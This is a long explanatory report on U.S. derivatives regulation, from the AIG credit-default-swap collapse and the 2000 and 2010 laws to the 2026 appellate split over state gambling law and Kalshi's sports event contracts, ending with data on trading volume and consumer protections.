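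On September 15, 2008, AIG's credit rating fell, and buyers asked for more collateral than it could raise. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $80 billion, and the government's total commitment later reached about $180 billion.

### The case against the 2000 Act

A month after the rescue, New York's insurance superintendent, Eric Dinallo, told the Senate Agriculture Committee that Congress had removed a protection nearly a century old. In his testimony, *The Role of Financial Derivatives in the Current Financial Crisis* (2008), he cited New York's bucket-shop law, which prohibits sales on margin if no one intends a real purchase. He said this "sounds exactly like a naked credit default swap". The 2000 Act had blocked the state from applying that law to the swaps and barred the SEC from regulating them except to pursue fraud. Dinallo concluded that a major cause of the crisis was "what we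 chose not to regulate".

In *Statement of Michael V. Dunn* (2008), CFTC commissioner Michael Dunn called the exclusion of swaps from his agency's jurisdiction the central flaw of the 2000 Act, but he did not ask for the return of state gambling law.

Stout went further than either official, arguing that the 2000 Act was the main cause of the crisis because it made speculative swaps enforceable outside an exchange for the first time. The old rule had pushed speculators onto exchanges, which required margin and made members guarantee one another's trades. Without that rule, she wrote, speculators could make bets many times larger than the market they were betting on. Subprime mortgages, the loans to borrowers with poor credit, totaled only about $1.3 trillion in 2007, yet American households lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth.

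That comparison does not show how much damage derivatives did. Much of the lost household wealth came from falling house and share prices, which can fall without swaps. A swap payment moves money from one party to another, so it destroys wealth only indirectly, such as when the loser's failure causes a panic. Stout was more cautious in *Risk, Speculation, and OTC Derivatives*, where she wrote that speculation "may have" dominated the market by 2008 and had contributed to the crisis.

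Three critics had answered an earlier version of Stout's argument, *Regulate OTC Derivatives by Deregulating Them* (2009), in the magazine that published it. One of them, the finance professor Jean Helwege, argued that Washington Mutual, Countrywide, Lehman Brothers and several other firms would have failed even if AIG had never sold a credit default swap. Those firms had lost money by making mortgages or holding mortgage securities. A policy analysis from the Cato Institute likewise found that losses on derivatives linked to mortgages were small relative to other losses, and that settling the swaps on Lehman's debt did not disrupt markets.

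The critics also disputed Stout's evidence that most of the trading was speculative. She had compared $67 trillion of credit default swaps with $15 trillion of American corporate bonds. Craig Pirrong, another finance professor, replied that she had counted $25 trillion of the swaps twice and compared worldwide swaps with American debts.

Peter Wallison, of the American Enterprise Institute, pointed out that passing one risk along a chain of dealers adds to the notional total each time. If a lender buys $10 million of protection from a dealer, who buys the same protection from an insurer, the total is $20 million although only $10 million is at risk. For the 1,000 companies and other borrowers with the most swaps written on them, netting offsetting contracts reduced the gross total from $15.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

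These corrections badly weaken Stout's figures, but not her concern about risk. The smaller total is accurate only if everyone in the chain pays, and AIG's failure put that in doubt. Wallison himself had "no doubt" that speculation was a major part of the market.

### Would state law have stopped AIG?

Probably no state would have used a bucket-shop law against a large bank. Banks traded swaps openly for years before the 1993 exemption, while those laws still applied, and Dinallo did not name any prosecutions. Large banks had far better lawyers than the bucket shops and much more political influence. They also had a reasonable defense. A credit default swap could let the buyer hand over the bond in return for payment, so a dealer could argue, as the Chicago Board of Trade had in *Christie*, that its contracts provided for real delivery.

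A customer's refusal to pay was a more realistic threat, and fear of it might have discouraged banks from buying naked swaps. But that fear probably would not have stopped most of AIG's business. According to Pirrong, the vast majority of AIG's contracts were with banks that owned the securities and were hedging them, so even the old courts would have enforced those contracts.

Stout replied that AIG and its largest customer, the investment bank Goldman Sachs, had traded swaps on bonds that neither of them owned. Both accounts may be partly right, because a dealer can buy protection to cover protection it has sold to someone else, in which case it owns no bond but is not betting on a default either. It is unclear how an earlier court would have treated that contract.

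Insurance law offered a better way to regulate covered swaps, and the 2000 Act had not displaced it. Insurers must hold reserves against their promises and, as Dinallo explained, may not sell policies that require them to post collateral after a downgrade. Those rules would have prohibited the terms that brought down AIG.

In 2000, someone asked New York's insurance department whether a credit default swap was insurance if the seller had to pay even when the buyer had lost nothing, and the department said no. Its answer applied only to naked swaps, but dealers treated it as a ruling on all credit default swaps, and the department did not correct them. It did not decide that covered swaps were insurance until September 2008, so New York went eight years without using a power that Congress had left it.

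The state might have had trouble enforcing such a decision, since dealers could have moved the business elsewhere. Federal supervision was also weak. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the whole AIG group because AIG owned a savings bank, but did not make the group hold enough money against its swaps.

Dinallo gave state regulation too much credit when he said it had protected AIG's insurance companies from the rest of the group. Some of AIG's life insurers also lost heavily after lending out securities and investing the cash they received in mortgage bonds. No one can divide AIG's losses neatly among these failures, but gaps in insurance and banking supervision explain more of the losses than the preemption of state bucket-shop laws does.

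Even a ban on AIG's swaps might have shifted the losses instead of preventing them. Pirrong argued that banks would have kept the risk of the mortgage securities, and the government would have had to rescue the banks directly. He conceded that banks had created and held somewhat more of these securities because AIG was willing to sell protection. Without that protection, banks might also have been more careful about what they bought.

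### What legal certainty did for hedging

Stout argued that hedgers had gained little from the 2000 Act because courts already enforced their contracts under the old common-law rule. But the CEA made no general exception for hedges. It allowed off-exchange contracts if the parties intended to deliver goods, and a manufacturer using a swap to protect itself against higher interest rates has nothing to deliver. Before 1993, that swap might have been unenforceable even though it was plainly a hedge.

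Hedgers also need people willing to take the other side of their contracts. Wallison gave the example of an airline that pays a hedge fund to guarantee the price of its fuel. The fund may later worry about the risk and want to pass some to a second fund. Neither fund uses jet fuel, so their contract would have been unenforceable under the old rule. Knowing this, the first fund might charge the airline more or turn it away.

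Stout thought courts could tell hedges from bets as they do in insurance, where a buyer must have an interest in the insured property. She argued that both parties want an enforceable contract, so they will exchange the information needed to prove that one of them is hedging. This may work when they sign the contract, but once the price has moved, the losing party has an incentive to deny that anyone was hedging, as customers had done since the 1880s.

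The SEC also saw some value in credit default swaps after the crisis. In *Testimony Concerning Credit Default Swaps*, Erik Sirri (2008) told Congress for the agency that firms could use them to adjust precisely how much they would lose if a borrower or an industry got into trouble.

Legal certainty therefore probably helped hedgers, but most of the benefit came from the 1993 exemption. The 2000 Act extended that exemption to more contracts and made it harder for the CFTC to revoke. Congress could have done both and still required sellers like AIG to hold capital or post margin from the start. A bank can still lose money on an enforceable contract if the other party cannot pay.

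### The settlement of 2010

New York announced on September 22, 2008, that it would regulate covered swaps as insurance starting in January 2009, but two months later it postponed the plan indefinitely. Dinallo (2008), in *Hearing to Review the Role of Credit Derivatives in the U.S. Economy*, told a House committee that it would be inefficient for New York to regulate some swaps while others fell under different rules or none. He preferred a single federal system that would make sellers hold enough capital, post margin and report their trades. He had used the threat of state regulation to press for that system, and he thought it had worked. The SEC's chairman had asked Congress for power over the market the day after New York's announcement.

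The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 did much of what Dinallo wanted. It repealed the exclusions that had kept most financial swaps outside the CEA, and required many swaps to go through a clearinghouse, which collects margin. Stout welcomed the change but warned that the CFTC had wide authority to weaken the clearing requirement.

Congress also blocked the approach that New York had proposed. Under a new provision in the U.S. Code, a swap "shall not be considered to be insurance" and "may not be regulated as an insurance contract" by any state. Dodd-Frank took away a state power that the 2000 Act had preserved, but this time Congress replaced it with federal rules on margin and clearing.

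The Act also kept state gambling law away from federally regulated swaps, but less directly. The CEA clause that expressly preempts gaming and bucket-shop laws still covers contracts that the CFTC exempts. But Congress deleted the clause's references to most of the exclusions it was repealing, and did not add swaps traded on licensed exchanges. Protection for those swaps depends mainly on the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction, which Dodd-Frank extended to swaps, and on the savings clause, which preserves state statutes for trades made outside exchanges and other registered entities.

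This mattered little in practice while the traders were banks and large companies, since no state was trying to prosecute them for gambling. It became important when exchanges such as Kalshi relied on Dodd-Frank's broad definition of a swap to sell sports contracts to the public. Bitnomial (2025), which operates another exchange, argued in a brief supporting Kalshi in a federal appeals court that the CEA preempts state regulation of trading on licensed exchanges, both expressly and by occupying the whole field, but state gambling regulators disagree.

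## Event contracts: how the courts have divided over state gambling law

Congress wrote the 2010 definition of a swap with banks in mind, but the wording is broad enough that an exchange could argue it covers a contract on a football game. The definition has six parts, most of which describe familiar financial contracts such as interest-rate swaps. The part at issue covers any contract for a payment that depends on whether, or to what extent, an "event or contingency" occurs. The event must be "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence", but neither party needs to own anything that the event might affect.

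### How a new contract reaches the public

The CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on a licensed exchange, and Congress barred ordinary members of the public from entering into swaps anywhere else. A company that wants to sell swaps to the public therefore needs a federal license, and once it has one, it can argue that no state may interfere.

The exchange can list a new contract without getting permission first. It files a written statement that the contract complies with the CEA and the CFTC's rules, and it can open trading on the next business day. Congress introduced this procedure, called self-certification, in 2000.

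In 2010 Congress adopted what lawyers call the special rule for event contracts. Under it, the CFTC "may determine" that an event contract is contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, an activity that federal or state law forbids, or something similar. After such a finding, no exchange may list the contract. Senator Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas told the Senate that it would be easy to build a contract around the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby or the Masters golf tournament. She thought the CFTC should prevent such contracts because they would serve no real commercial purpose.

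The CFTC went further in 2011. Its rule 40.11 provided that an exchange "shall not list" a contract that involved gaming or the other named activities, but it also let the agency put a suspect contract through a 90-day review and then approve or disapprove it. These two provisions are hard to reconcile. If the rule already prohibited every gaming contract, the CFTC had little to review except whether a contract involved gaming at all, and the prohibition was redundant if the review was supposed to decide whether an exchange could list the contract.

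### From election markets to football

In 1988 faculty at the University of Iowa opened the first modern event market, which let people trade small sums on the presidential election. CFTC staff later agreed to leave the market alone as long as the stakes stayed low. Commercial exchanges had less success. In 2012 the CFTC used the special rule to forbid election contracts on the North American Derivatives Exchange. In December 2020 another exchange, ErisX, self-certified contracts on professional football games, intended for sportsbooks and other businesses with money at risk on the results. The CFTC began a 90-day review, and ErisX withdrew the contracts before the review ended.

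Kalshi received its federal license in 2020. In June 2023 it self-certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, and that September the CFTC prohibited them on the grounds that they involved gaming and activity that some states outlaw. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal judge in Washington ruled that an election is not a game and that the contracts did not involve unlawful activity as the special rule uses the term. An appeals court refused to suspend her decision, so Kalshi could offer the contracts before the November election. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

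Both sides made arguments in that appeal that mattered later. Kalshi, arguing that elections were not gaming, wrote that the "classic example" of a gaming contract was one on the outcome of a sporting event, and that Congress did not want sports betting on derivatives markets. The CFTC wrote that event contracts "never violate state law" when they trade on a licensed exchange, because federal law preempts state law there. Kalshi (2026) quoted that sentence in its complaint against Tennessee's gambling regulators.

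Crypto.com, which had bought the North American Derivatives Exchange, listed sports contracts in December 2024, and Kalshi followed in January 2025. Kalshi's customers could soon trade on point spreads, on whether a named player would score, and on combinations that pay only if every part comes true. In March 2025, Nevada and New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop. Nevada accused it of accepting sports bets without a license, and New Jersey relied partly on its constitution's ban on betting on certain college games. Kalshi sued both states.

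Trial judges disagreed about whether states could enforce their gambling laws against the exchanges. Judges in New Jersey, Tennessee and Arizona blocked enforcement, while judges in Maryland, Ohio and New York refused to. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026) reports that a judge in Michigan also refused, ruling against the exchange Polymarket in March 2026. Andrew Gordon, a federal judge in Nevada, changed his mind. He protected Kalshi from state enforcement in April 2025, refused to protect Crypto.com in October, and then withdrew Kalshi's protection.

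### "Team A wins on Sunday"

Suppose Kalshi lists a contract that pays out if Team A wins on Sunday, and a customer in Las Vegas buys $10 worth.

Kalshi reads the statute to mean that Team A's victory is an event because it is something that happens. The victory could also have economic consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks and local businesses. The customer's payment depends on that event, which makes the contract a swap under Kalshi's reading. Kalshi has a federal license and has certified the contract, and the CFTC has not used the special rule to forbid it. Kalshi therefore argues that Nevada can't require a gambling license for the contract, just as it couldn't for a future on Treasury bonds.

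Nevada defends the reading that Judge Gordon adopted when he changed his mind, which is that the event is the game and Team A's victory is only its outcome. Nevada argues that a contract on whether the game takes place could be a swap, since a cancellation would cost the broadcaster and the stadium a great deal, but that a contract on who wins is not, because any effect on sponsors or bars is too remote from the result. Listing the contract on a licensed exchange doesn't make it a swap, because such exchanges can also list products outside the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction. And even if it were a swap, rule 40.11 prohibited Kalshi from listing it. In Nevada's view, a customer in Las Vegas who buys a $10 contract on a football game has placed a bet with a company that has no Nevada license.

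Each reading has awkward implications. If Kalshi is right, the same $10 bet at a Caesars sportsbook is also a swap, and the customer has broken federal law by making it outside a licensed exchange. If Nevada is right that no bet on a game can be a swap, it is harder to explain why Congress asked the CFTC to decide whether gaming contracts were contrary to the public interest. Gordon's distinction between events and outcomes is also difficult to apply outside sports. A contract on whether the Federal Reserve will raise interest rates depends on the outcome of a meeting, even though that outcome has clear financial consequences.

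### The Third Circuit rules for Kalshi

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for a group of states that includes New Jersey, was the first appeals court to rule. On April 6, 2026, two of the three judges hearing *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* upheld the order protecting Kalshi.

Judge Porter, writing for the majority, read the definition of a swap literally. New Jersey wanted to limit it to events "joined or connected" with a financial instrument or measure, but Porter replied that Congress had required only an association with a potential consequence. He answered the objection that bingo games and ping-pong matches would then be swaps too by saying that Kalshi had not claimed this. He added that Congress had let the CFTC and the SEC define the term further, and that the agencies had already excluded some consumer transactions.

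Porter then had to decide which field Congress had occupied. New Jersey described the field as sports gambling, which states have long regulated. Kalshi described it as trading on licensed exchanges, where the CFTC's jurisdiction is exclusive. Porter accepted Kalshi's description, and most of his conclusions followed from that choice. The CEA preserves state statutes for trades made outside licensed exchanges, but Kalshi's trades took place on one. The general savings clause did not help New Jersey either, because it begins with "except as hereinabove provided", which the Senate committee had added in 1974.

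Porter also found obstacle preemption. He reasoned that Congress had created the CFTC to replace a patchwork of state rules, and that a state that closed part of a national exchange to its residents would bring the patchwork back. He thought the text was clear enough to overcome any presumption against preemption. He noted that states had long regulated gambling within their borders but not across them, while the federal government had regulated derivatives for more than a century.

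Judge Roth dissented. She had visited Kalshi's page for an NFL game and found bets on the winner, the point spread, the total score and whether a given player would score a touchdown. She considered them virtually indistinguishable from those offered by online sportsbooks. She conceded that, on a plain reading, they "fit comfortably within the statutory definition" of a swap, but she did not decide whether they were swaps.

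Her main disagreement was about preemption. She considered trading on licensed exchanges too narrow a part of futures trading for federal law to displace a traditional state power there unless Congress said so clearly. She did not think Congress had occupied the field, because the savings clauses left some room for state law. She also rejected the argument that Kalshi could not comply with both federal and state law. CFTC rules require an exchange to give traders impartial access to its markets, but in her view this did not oblige Kalshi to offer every contract in every state. New Jersey's lawyer had told the court that another company, Sporttrade, already offered event contracts there under both sets of rules.

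Roth also pointed out that the 2000 clause on state gaming and bucket-shop laws does not mention trades on licensed exchanges. The omission could support either side. Congress may have wanted state gambling laws to keep applying on exchanges, but it may equally have thought that the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction already displaced those laws there. The contracts named in the clause needed separate protection because they were largely outside the CFTC's supervision.

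The ruling is also less final than Porter's language suggests. Kalshi had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case continues. In the Third Circuit, a company seeking one has to show only a "reasonable chance" of winning, which can be less than an even chance.

### The Ninth Circuit rules for Nevada

The Ninth Circuit covers Nevada and eight other western states. On August 28, 2026, three of its judges unanimously held in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026) that Kalshi was not likely to win its case, and they let Nevada enforce its gambling laws against Kalshi's sports contracts. The Ninth Circuit (2026) ruled against Crypto.com in a separate decision the same day.

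Judge Ryan Nelson accepted much of Kalshi's argument about preemption. He declined to apply the presumption against preemption, following the Supreme Court's 2016 suggestion that it does not apply to express preemption clauses, and he read the CEA's grant of exclusive jurisdiction as such a clause. The CEA does not say in so many words that it displaces state law on licensed exchanges, but Nelson thought "exclusive" necessarily shut out the states and that Congress did not need "magic words". On his reading, a state could not regulate a weather swap on a licensed exchange, for example, and Kalshi would probably have won if its sports contracts were swaps.

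Nelson admitted that some dictionaries supported Kalshi's definition of "event". But he wrote that people do not ordinarily use the word for the number of touchdowns a quarterback throws, and that dictionaries call its use to mean "outcome" archaic or rare. Since the wording did not settle the question, he turned to context. The other parts of the definition of a swap mostly concern interest rates, currencies and similar financial measures. He also argued that swaps help people hedge risks they already have, while a sports contract creates a new risk. This last argument is weaker than it seems, because a naked credit default swap also creates a new risk, and those were among the contracts that Congress wanted to regulate in 2010.

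Nelson's stronger argument was that Kalshi's reading would cover too much. If a bet on Team A is a swap on Kalshi, it is also a swap at Caesars, and Congress would have outlawed every sportsbook in the country without mentioning them. Porter had dismissed the ping-pong example as far-fetched, but Nelson pointed out that Kalshi already listed table-tennis matches. He also thought that almost anything eventually has some economic effect, so "associated with" had to mean a closer connection.

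Nelson also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. States and Native American tribes had regulated gambling for generations, and 39 states and the District of Columbia supported Nevada in the case. He did not believe Congress had transferred that power to the CFTC through the words "event" and "associated with" in a law about Wall Street. Kalshi had also advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states", which made it hard to argue that its contracts were not sports bets.

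The judge also ruled for Nevada because Rule 40.11 prohibited gaming contracts, and the CFTC's failure to enforce the rule did not make them lawful. He illustrated the point with life insurance, which the CFTC does not consider a swap. If Kalshi self-certified a life-insurance policy as a contract on the "event" of someone's death and the CFTC did nothing, no one would conclude that all fifty states had lost the power to regulate that policy. The example shows a weakness in self-certification, which lets a company file a form and claim that the form has displaced state law before any federal official has examined the product.

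Kalshi's arguments for other forms of preemption also failed. Nelson thought Kalshi could comply with both federal and Nevada law by using location checks to block customers in Nevada, as other gambling companies do. He agreed that Congress had occupied the field of swaps on licensed exchanges, but he saw Nevada's laws as aimed at gambling, which was outside that field. He sent the dispute over Kalshi's election contracts back to Judge Gordon, who had not analyzed those contracts separately.

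Judge Kenneth Lee agreed with the result but had doubts about the special rule. Congress wrote that the CFTC "may" prohibit gaming contracts, which seemed to accept that the agency might allow some, so perhaps a few unusual sports events could support a swap. He did not think the court had to resolve this while rule 40.11 remained in force. His opinion left Kalshi an opening if the CFTC changed that rule.

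The judges disregarded what members of Congress had said in 2010, and people involved at the time now disagree with each other. Lincoln joined a brief supporting Kalshi against New Jersey, despite her speech about the Super Bowl. According to Coin Insider, Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, filed a brief in the Sixth Circuit arguing that the contracts are not swaps.

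Critics say the decision narrowed the statute too much. A CFTC spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Hands States Victory in Prediction Market Jurisdiction Fight* accused the court of inventing an exception, when the only ones in the statute were "onions and movie box office receipts". The law firm Katten notes in *Sports Bets or Swaps* that the court did not address another part of the swap definition. Katten is not neutral, since it represented Bitnomial on Kalshi's side in the Third Circuit, but a later court could still rule for Kalshi under that part.

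### The Sixth Circuit goes further

Trial judges in Ohio and Tennessee, which are both in the Sixth Circuit, had reached opposite results. On September 25, 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled for both states in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026). The three judges were unanimous, according to Tupikova's *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law* (2026).

Judge Julia Smith Gibbons wrote that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts were swaps. She also held that even if they were, the CEA did not preempt the two states' gambling laws, either expressly or by implication. The Ninth Circuit had not made that second holding.

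Ohio had argued for this second holding in July, contending that "exclusive jurisdiction" excluded only other federal regulators, according to O'Boyle (2026), *Sixth Circuit Judge To Kalshi*. The trial judge, Sarah Morrison of the Southern District of Ohio, had taken a less extreme position in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Schuler*. She accepted that the clause displaced some state law but left states free to regulate matters "tangential" to trading. She also cited the express clause on gaming and bucket shops, which Roth later used in her dissent.

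The Sixth Circuit's view had become firmer over the summer. *Where the Preemption Fight Over Prediction Markets Stands* (ElHachem, 2026) reports that in April, when the court refused Kalshi temporary protection during the appeal, it described the preemption arguments as "largely in equipoise", or evenly balanced. In that order, the court treated sports gambling as the relevant field and applied the presumption against preemption, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi’s Sports Contract Cases Turn on Three Textual Hurdles*. Porter had chosen the narrower field of exchange trading, and this difference explains much of the disagreement between the two courts.

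The second holding could reach beyond sports. If state gambling law can apply to a genuine swap on a licensed exchange, a state might try to use its bucket-shop law against stock-index futures, as Walter Auch suggested in 1981. Courts could prevent this by limiting the holding to laws aimed at sports betting. But they would then have to explain why Congress stopped states from applying the old gambling laws to licensed exchanges but allowed them to apply the newer ones.

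The lawyer Levi Giovanetto also observes in *Where The 3 Prediction Market Appellate Rulings Diverge* that the three courts disagree about the scope of preemption as well as the classification of the contracts. If the Supreme Court decided only that a bet on Team A is a swap, it would remove Nelson's main reason for ruling against Kalshi in Nevada, but Ohio and Tennessee could still win on the Sixth Circuit's second holding.

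### The CFTC changes sides

The CFTC's position on sports contracts has changed more than its position on state power. In 2024 it told a court that states could not regulate event contracts on licensed exchanges, while it was trying to keep election contracts off those exchanges. Under that view, federal officials rather than state officials would decide which bets to forbid. By 2026 the CFTC was allowing the bets and asking courts to keep states from regulating them.

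The CFTC gradually moved toward opposing the states. In September 2025 it warned exchanges to prepare for the states possibly winning, including by planning how to close out customers' contracts. In January 2026 its new chairman, Michael Selig, said the agency had a responsibility to defend its exclusive jurisdiction. On February 17 the agency told the Ninth Circuit that the states were undermining that jurisdiction. The same day, the court declined to stop Nevada from acting against Kalshi during the company's appeal, and the state immediately sued Kalshi in its own courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued by Nevada After Ninth Circuit Clears the Way* (2026).

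The agency later filed a brief against Ohio as well. According to Lofchie's *CFTC Argues for Federal Preemption of State Gambling Law*, the agency relied on the changes Congress made in 1974, when it removed the old savings clause. The agency also argued that a state ban would stop an exchange from giving all traders impartial access.

In the 1970s the CFTC filed briefs against state officials who pursued option sellers. In the dispute over event contracts, it has also sued states itself. ElHachem dates the federal government's first injunction, in Arizona, to May 5, 2026. By the time of the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the agency had challenged regulators in nine states, and in late October it sued Utah, which has brought criminal charges. Federal courts generally refuse to interrupt a state prosecution at the defendant's request once it has begun, so an exchange has good reason to sue before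 a state charges it.

The CFTC also rewrote rule 40.11, which had helped the states. It asked for public comments in March 2026 and later proposed an amendment, which it said simply put its longstanding practice of case-by-case review into writing. On December 4 it approved the final version, "Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations", which also adds an appendix, as Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports. The amended rule treats sports contracts as a federal matter.

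The CFTC's new rule replaces the blanket prohibition with a two-step public-interest test, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). The special rule had always involved two questions: whether a contract involves gaming or another named activity, and whether it is contrary to the public interest. In the 2011 prohibition, the CFTC answered the second question in advance for every contract. Gayed adds that the CFTC had proposed strict rules on advertising to the public a day earlier. The new test takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), so it cannot apply before February 2027.

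### How much weight the new rule carries

Courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give some respect to an agency's interpretation, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. If Congress left a decision to the agency, a court checks whether the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons.

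Congress left it to the CFTC to decide whether gaming contracts are contrary to the public interest. An agency that "may" forbid them can presumably stop forbidding them if it explains the change. Once the new rule takes effect, states will lose the argument that federal law already prohibits sports contracts. Nelson had written that the old prohibition would apply until the CFTC amended it, and Lee will have to address the question he set aside.

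The CFTC has much less power to decide that Team A's victory is an "event" under the definition of a swap, because that is a question of what the statute means. Nelson refused to defer to the agency even on the meaning of "gaming". The agency's history weakens its case further. It adopted the 2011 prohibition a year after Congress acted, said the prohibition was meant to prevent gambling through the futures markets, and kept it for fifteen years. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts* lists the weight of the CFTC's interpretations as an open question.

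Kalshi could answer with Porter's point that Congress authorized regulators to define "swap" further. That may be the kind of delegation courts must respect after *Loper Bright*. But Congress gave this power to the CFTC and SEC jointly, and the CFTC issued the December rule alone. A court might also doubt that the power to clarify a definition lets an agency bring a whole industry within that definition.

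Kalshi has already used the rule change to seek a rehearing by the full Sixth Circuit, arguing that the CFTC's proposals "substantially undermine" the September ruling, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*. The final rule weakens any argument that relied on the old prohibition, but it does not refute the court's holding that state gambling law applies even if the contracts are swaps, since a federal decision to permit a product does not by itself override state law. Brandeis made a similar point in *Dickson* when he wrote that the Grain Futures Act did not validate any trades.

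### The petitions at the Supreme Court

New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision, according to the law firm Freshfields. As of December 6, 2026, the Court has not said whether it will grant any of the pending petitions in the dispute. Disagreement among appeals courts is one of the most common reasons the Court takes a case. This disagreement is unusually direct because Kalshi sells the same contracts under the same federal license in all the states involved.

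The justices also have reasons to wait. All three appeals concerned preliminary injunctions, so no appeals court has reviewed a final judgment. The courts also ruled while the 2011 prohibition was in force, and the Supreme Court could tell them to reconsider in light of the new rule. That would make the most sense for the Ninth Circuit, where both opinions relied on the prohibition, and less for the Third Circuit, where Kalshi won despite it. Another appeal, from Maryland, was still pending in the Fourth Circuit when the Ninth ruled.

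For now, New Jersey may not enforce its gambling laws against Kalshi's sports contracts, while the Ninth Circuit's decision allows Nevada to enforce its own.

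## What federally listed event contracts have done for customers and markets

Event contracts grew from a niche business into a rival of the sportsbooks while judges disagreed about them. Combined trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest platforms, rose from roughly $9 billion in 2024 to more than $40 billion in 2025, according to Arnold & Porter. Part of that total was traded on Polymarket's international platform, which has no federal license but is accessible to Americans who use software to hide their location. Federally licensed exchanges alone traded more than $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June proposal that led to its December rule.

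Trading grew much faster in 2026. Kalshi's volume reached about $142 billion between July and September (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*). The statistics website Exploding Topics puts October alone at $98.2 billion.

### How much money is at stake

These totals greatly exceed the money customers put at risk, because they count every contract at its face value of $1. A customer who spends $10 on contracts at 40 cents adds $25 to the total, and one who spends $10 on contracts at one cent adds $1,000. Parlays, which combine several bets and pay only if all of them win, inflate the totals most because they are usually cheap. On a Saturday in September 2026, Kalshi traded a record $3.01 billion. Long-shot parlays made up 38 percent of that, or about $1.1 billion, but customers staked only $4.1 million on them, according to *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*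 (Tupikova 2026).

Estimates of cash staked are more useful for comparison with sportsbooks. The trade publication Gambling Insider estimated that Kalshi's customers staked $11.4 billion in August 2026, at least 61 percent of it (about $7 billion) on sports, according to a summary by on360.ca. Licensed American sportsbooks took an average of $13.5 billion a month in bets in the first quarter, so Kalshi's sports business was perhaps half the size of theirs. The comparison is rough because the months differ and exchanges and sportsbooks count bets differently.

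Sports account for most of Kalshi's trading, whether measured by face value or by cash. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova 2026) reports that sports contracts and combinations made up about 85 percent of volume at face value in the 30 days before November 20. Much of the remaining cash in August went into bets, many lasting 15 minutes, on cryptocurrency and commodity prices. Contracts on interest rates, inflation and similar measures, which most resemble ordinary swaps, attracted 0.6 percent.

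Politics made up 90 percent of Kalshi's volume in October and November 2024, before it listed sports contracts, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. Radde (2026) found in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* that traders put $2.7 billion into contracts on the 2026 elections, compared with $8.5 billion on those of 2024. Presidential elections attract more interest than midterms, but the growth since 2024 clearly came from contracts on other subjects.

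At least ten companies have entered the event-contract business or announced plans to, including DraftKings, FanDuel and Fanatics, which already ran sportsbooks. Some companies run exchanges, while others, such as the stockbroker Robinhood, mainly bring customers to them.

### Access and protections

Texas, California and Georgia prohibit all sports betting (National Conference of State Legislatures, 2026), but Kalshi offered sports contracts there under its federal license. It also accepted customers at 18, while most states with legal sports betting set the minimum age at 21. These are the clearest effects of federal jurisdiction, since a state-licensed sportsbook could not have served residents of those three states or customers below a state's minimum age.

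The polling firm SSRS found that 5 percent of adults, and 11 percent of men aged 18 to 34, traded on sports through prediction markets (*How many Americans use prediction markets for sports*). Kalshi's youngest customers had traded an estimated $3.9 billion in sports and parlay-type contracts by the end of August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Young Kalshi users have traded an estimated $3.9B on sports*).

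The two kinds of business also operate under different rules. State rules vary, so the left-hand column gives the usual position.

| | State-licensed sportsbook | Federally listed contract |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | Usually 21 | 18 on Kalshi |
| Self-exclusion | States usually keep a list that binds every licensed sportsbook | No uniform federal requirement |
| Advertising | State gambling rules | General ban on fraud; the CFTC proposed specific rules in December 2026 |
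| Deposit limits | Many states make sportsbooks offer them | Exchanges decide; Kalshi suggests limits to some customers |
| Customers' money | States often require a reserve or separate account | Federal rules require brokers to keep it separate and clearinghouses to safeguard it |
| Insider trading | States usually bar athletes and officials from betting on their own sport | Federal law prohibits trading on misused confidential information |
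| Complaints | The state regulator usually hears disputes | No uniform federal procedure |
| State gambling tax | Yes, 51 percent of online revenue in New York | None, if federal law displaces state gambling law |

The federal rules are at least as strict as state rules about theft and cheating, which futures regulators have dealt with since the 1930s. They are much weaker on gambling harm, because Congress did not write the CEA for customers who might need help to stop trading. The National Conference of State Legislatures notes that federal rules do not uniformly require problem-gambling resources or age checks.

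Exchanges can add protections voluntarily, and Gouker reports that Kalshi introduced some for customers aged 18 to 20 in October 2026. But the exchange, which profits from trading, decides when these protections apply. One young customer lost about $800 without being prompted to limit his deposits, because the amount was too low to trigger a prompt, a Kalshi representative told ABC17 News.

New York City Council investigators reported in November 2026 that prediction-market companies had used deceptive marketing to attract young people. Polymarket acknowledged problems with a program that ran from January to June, whose social media advertisements showed fake profits on a mock trading site. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) quotes the findings.

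### Who wins and who loses

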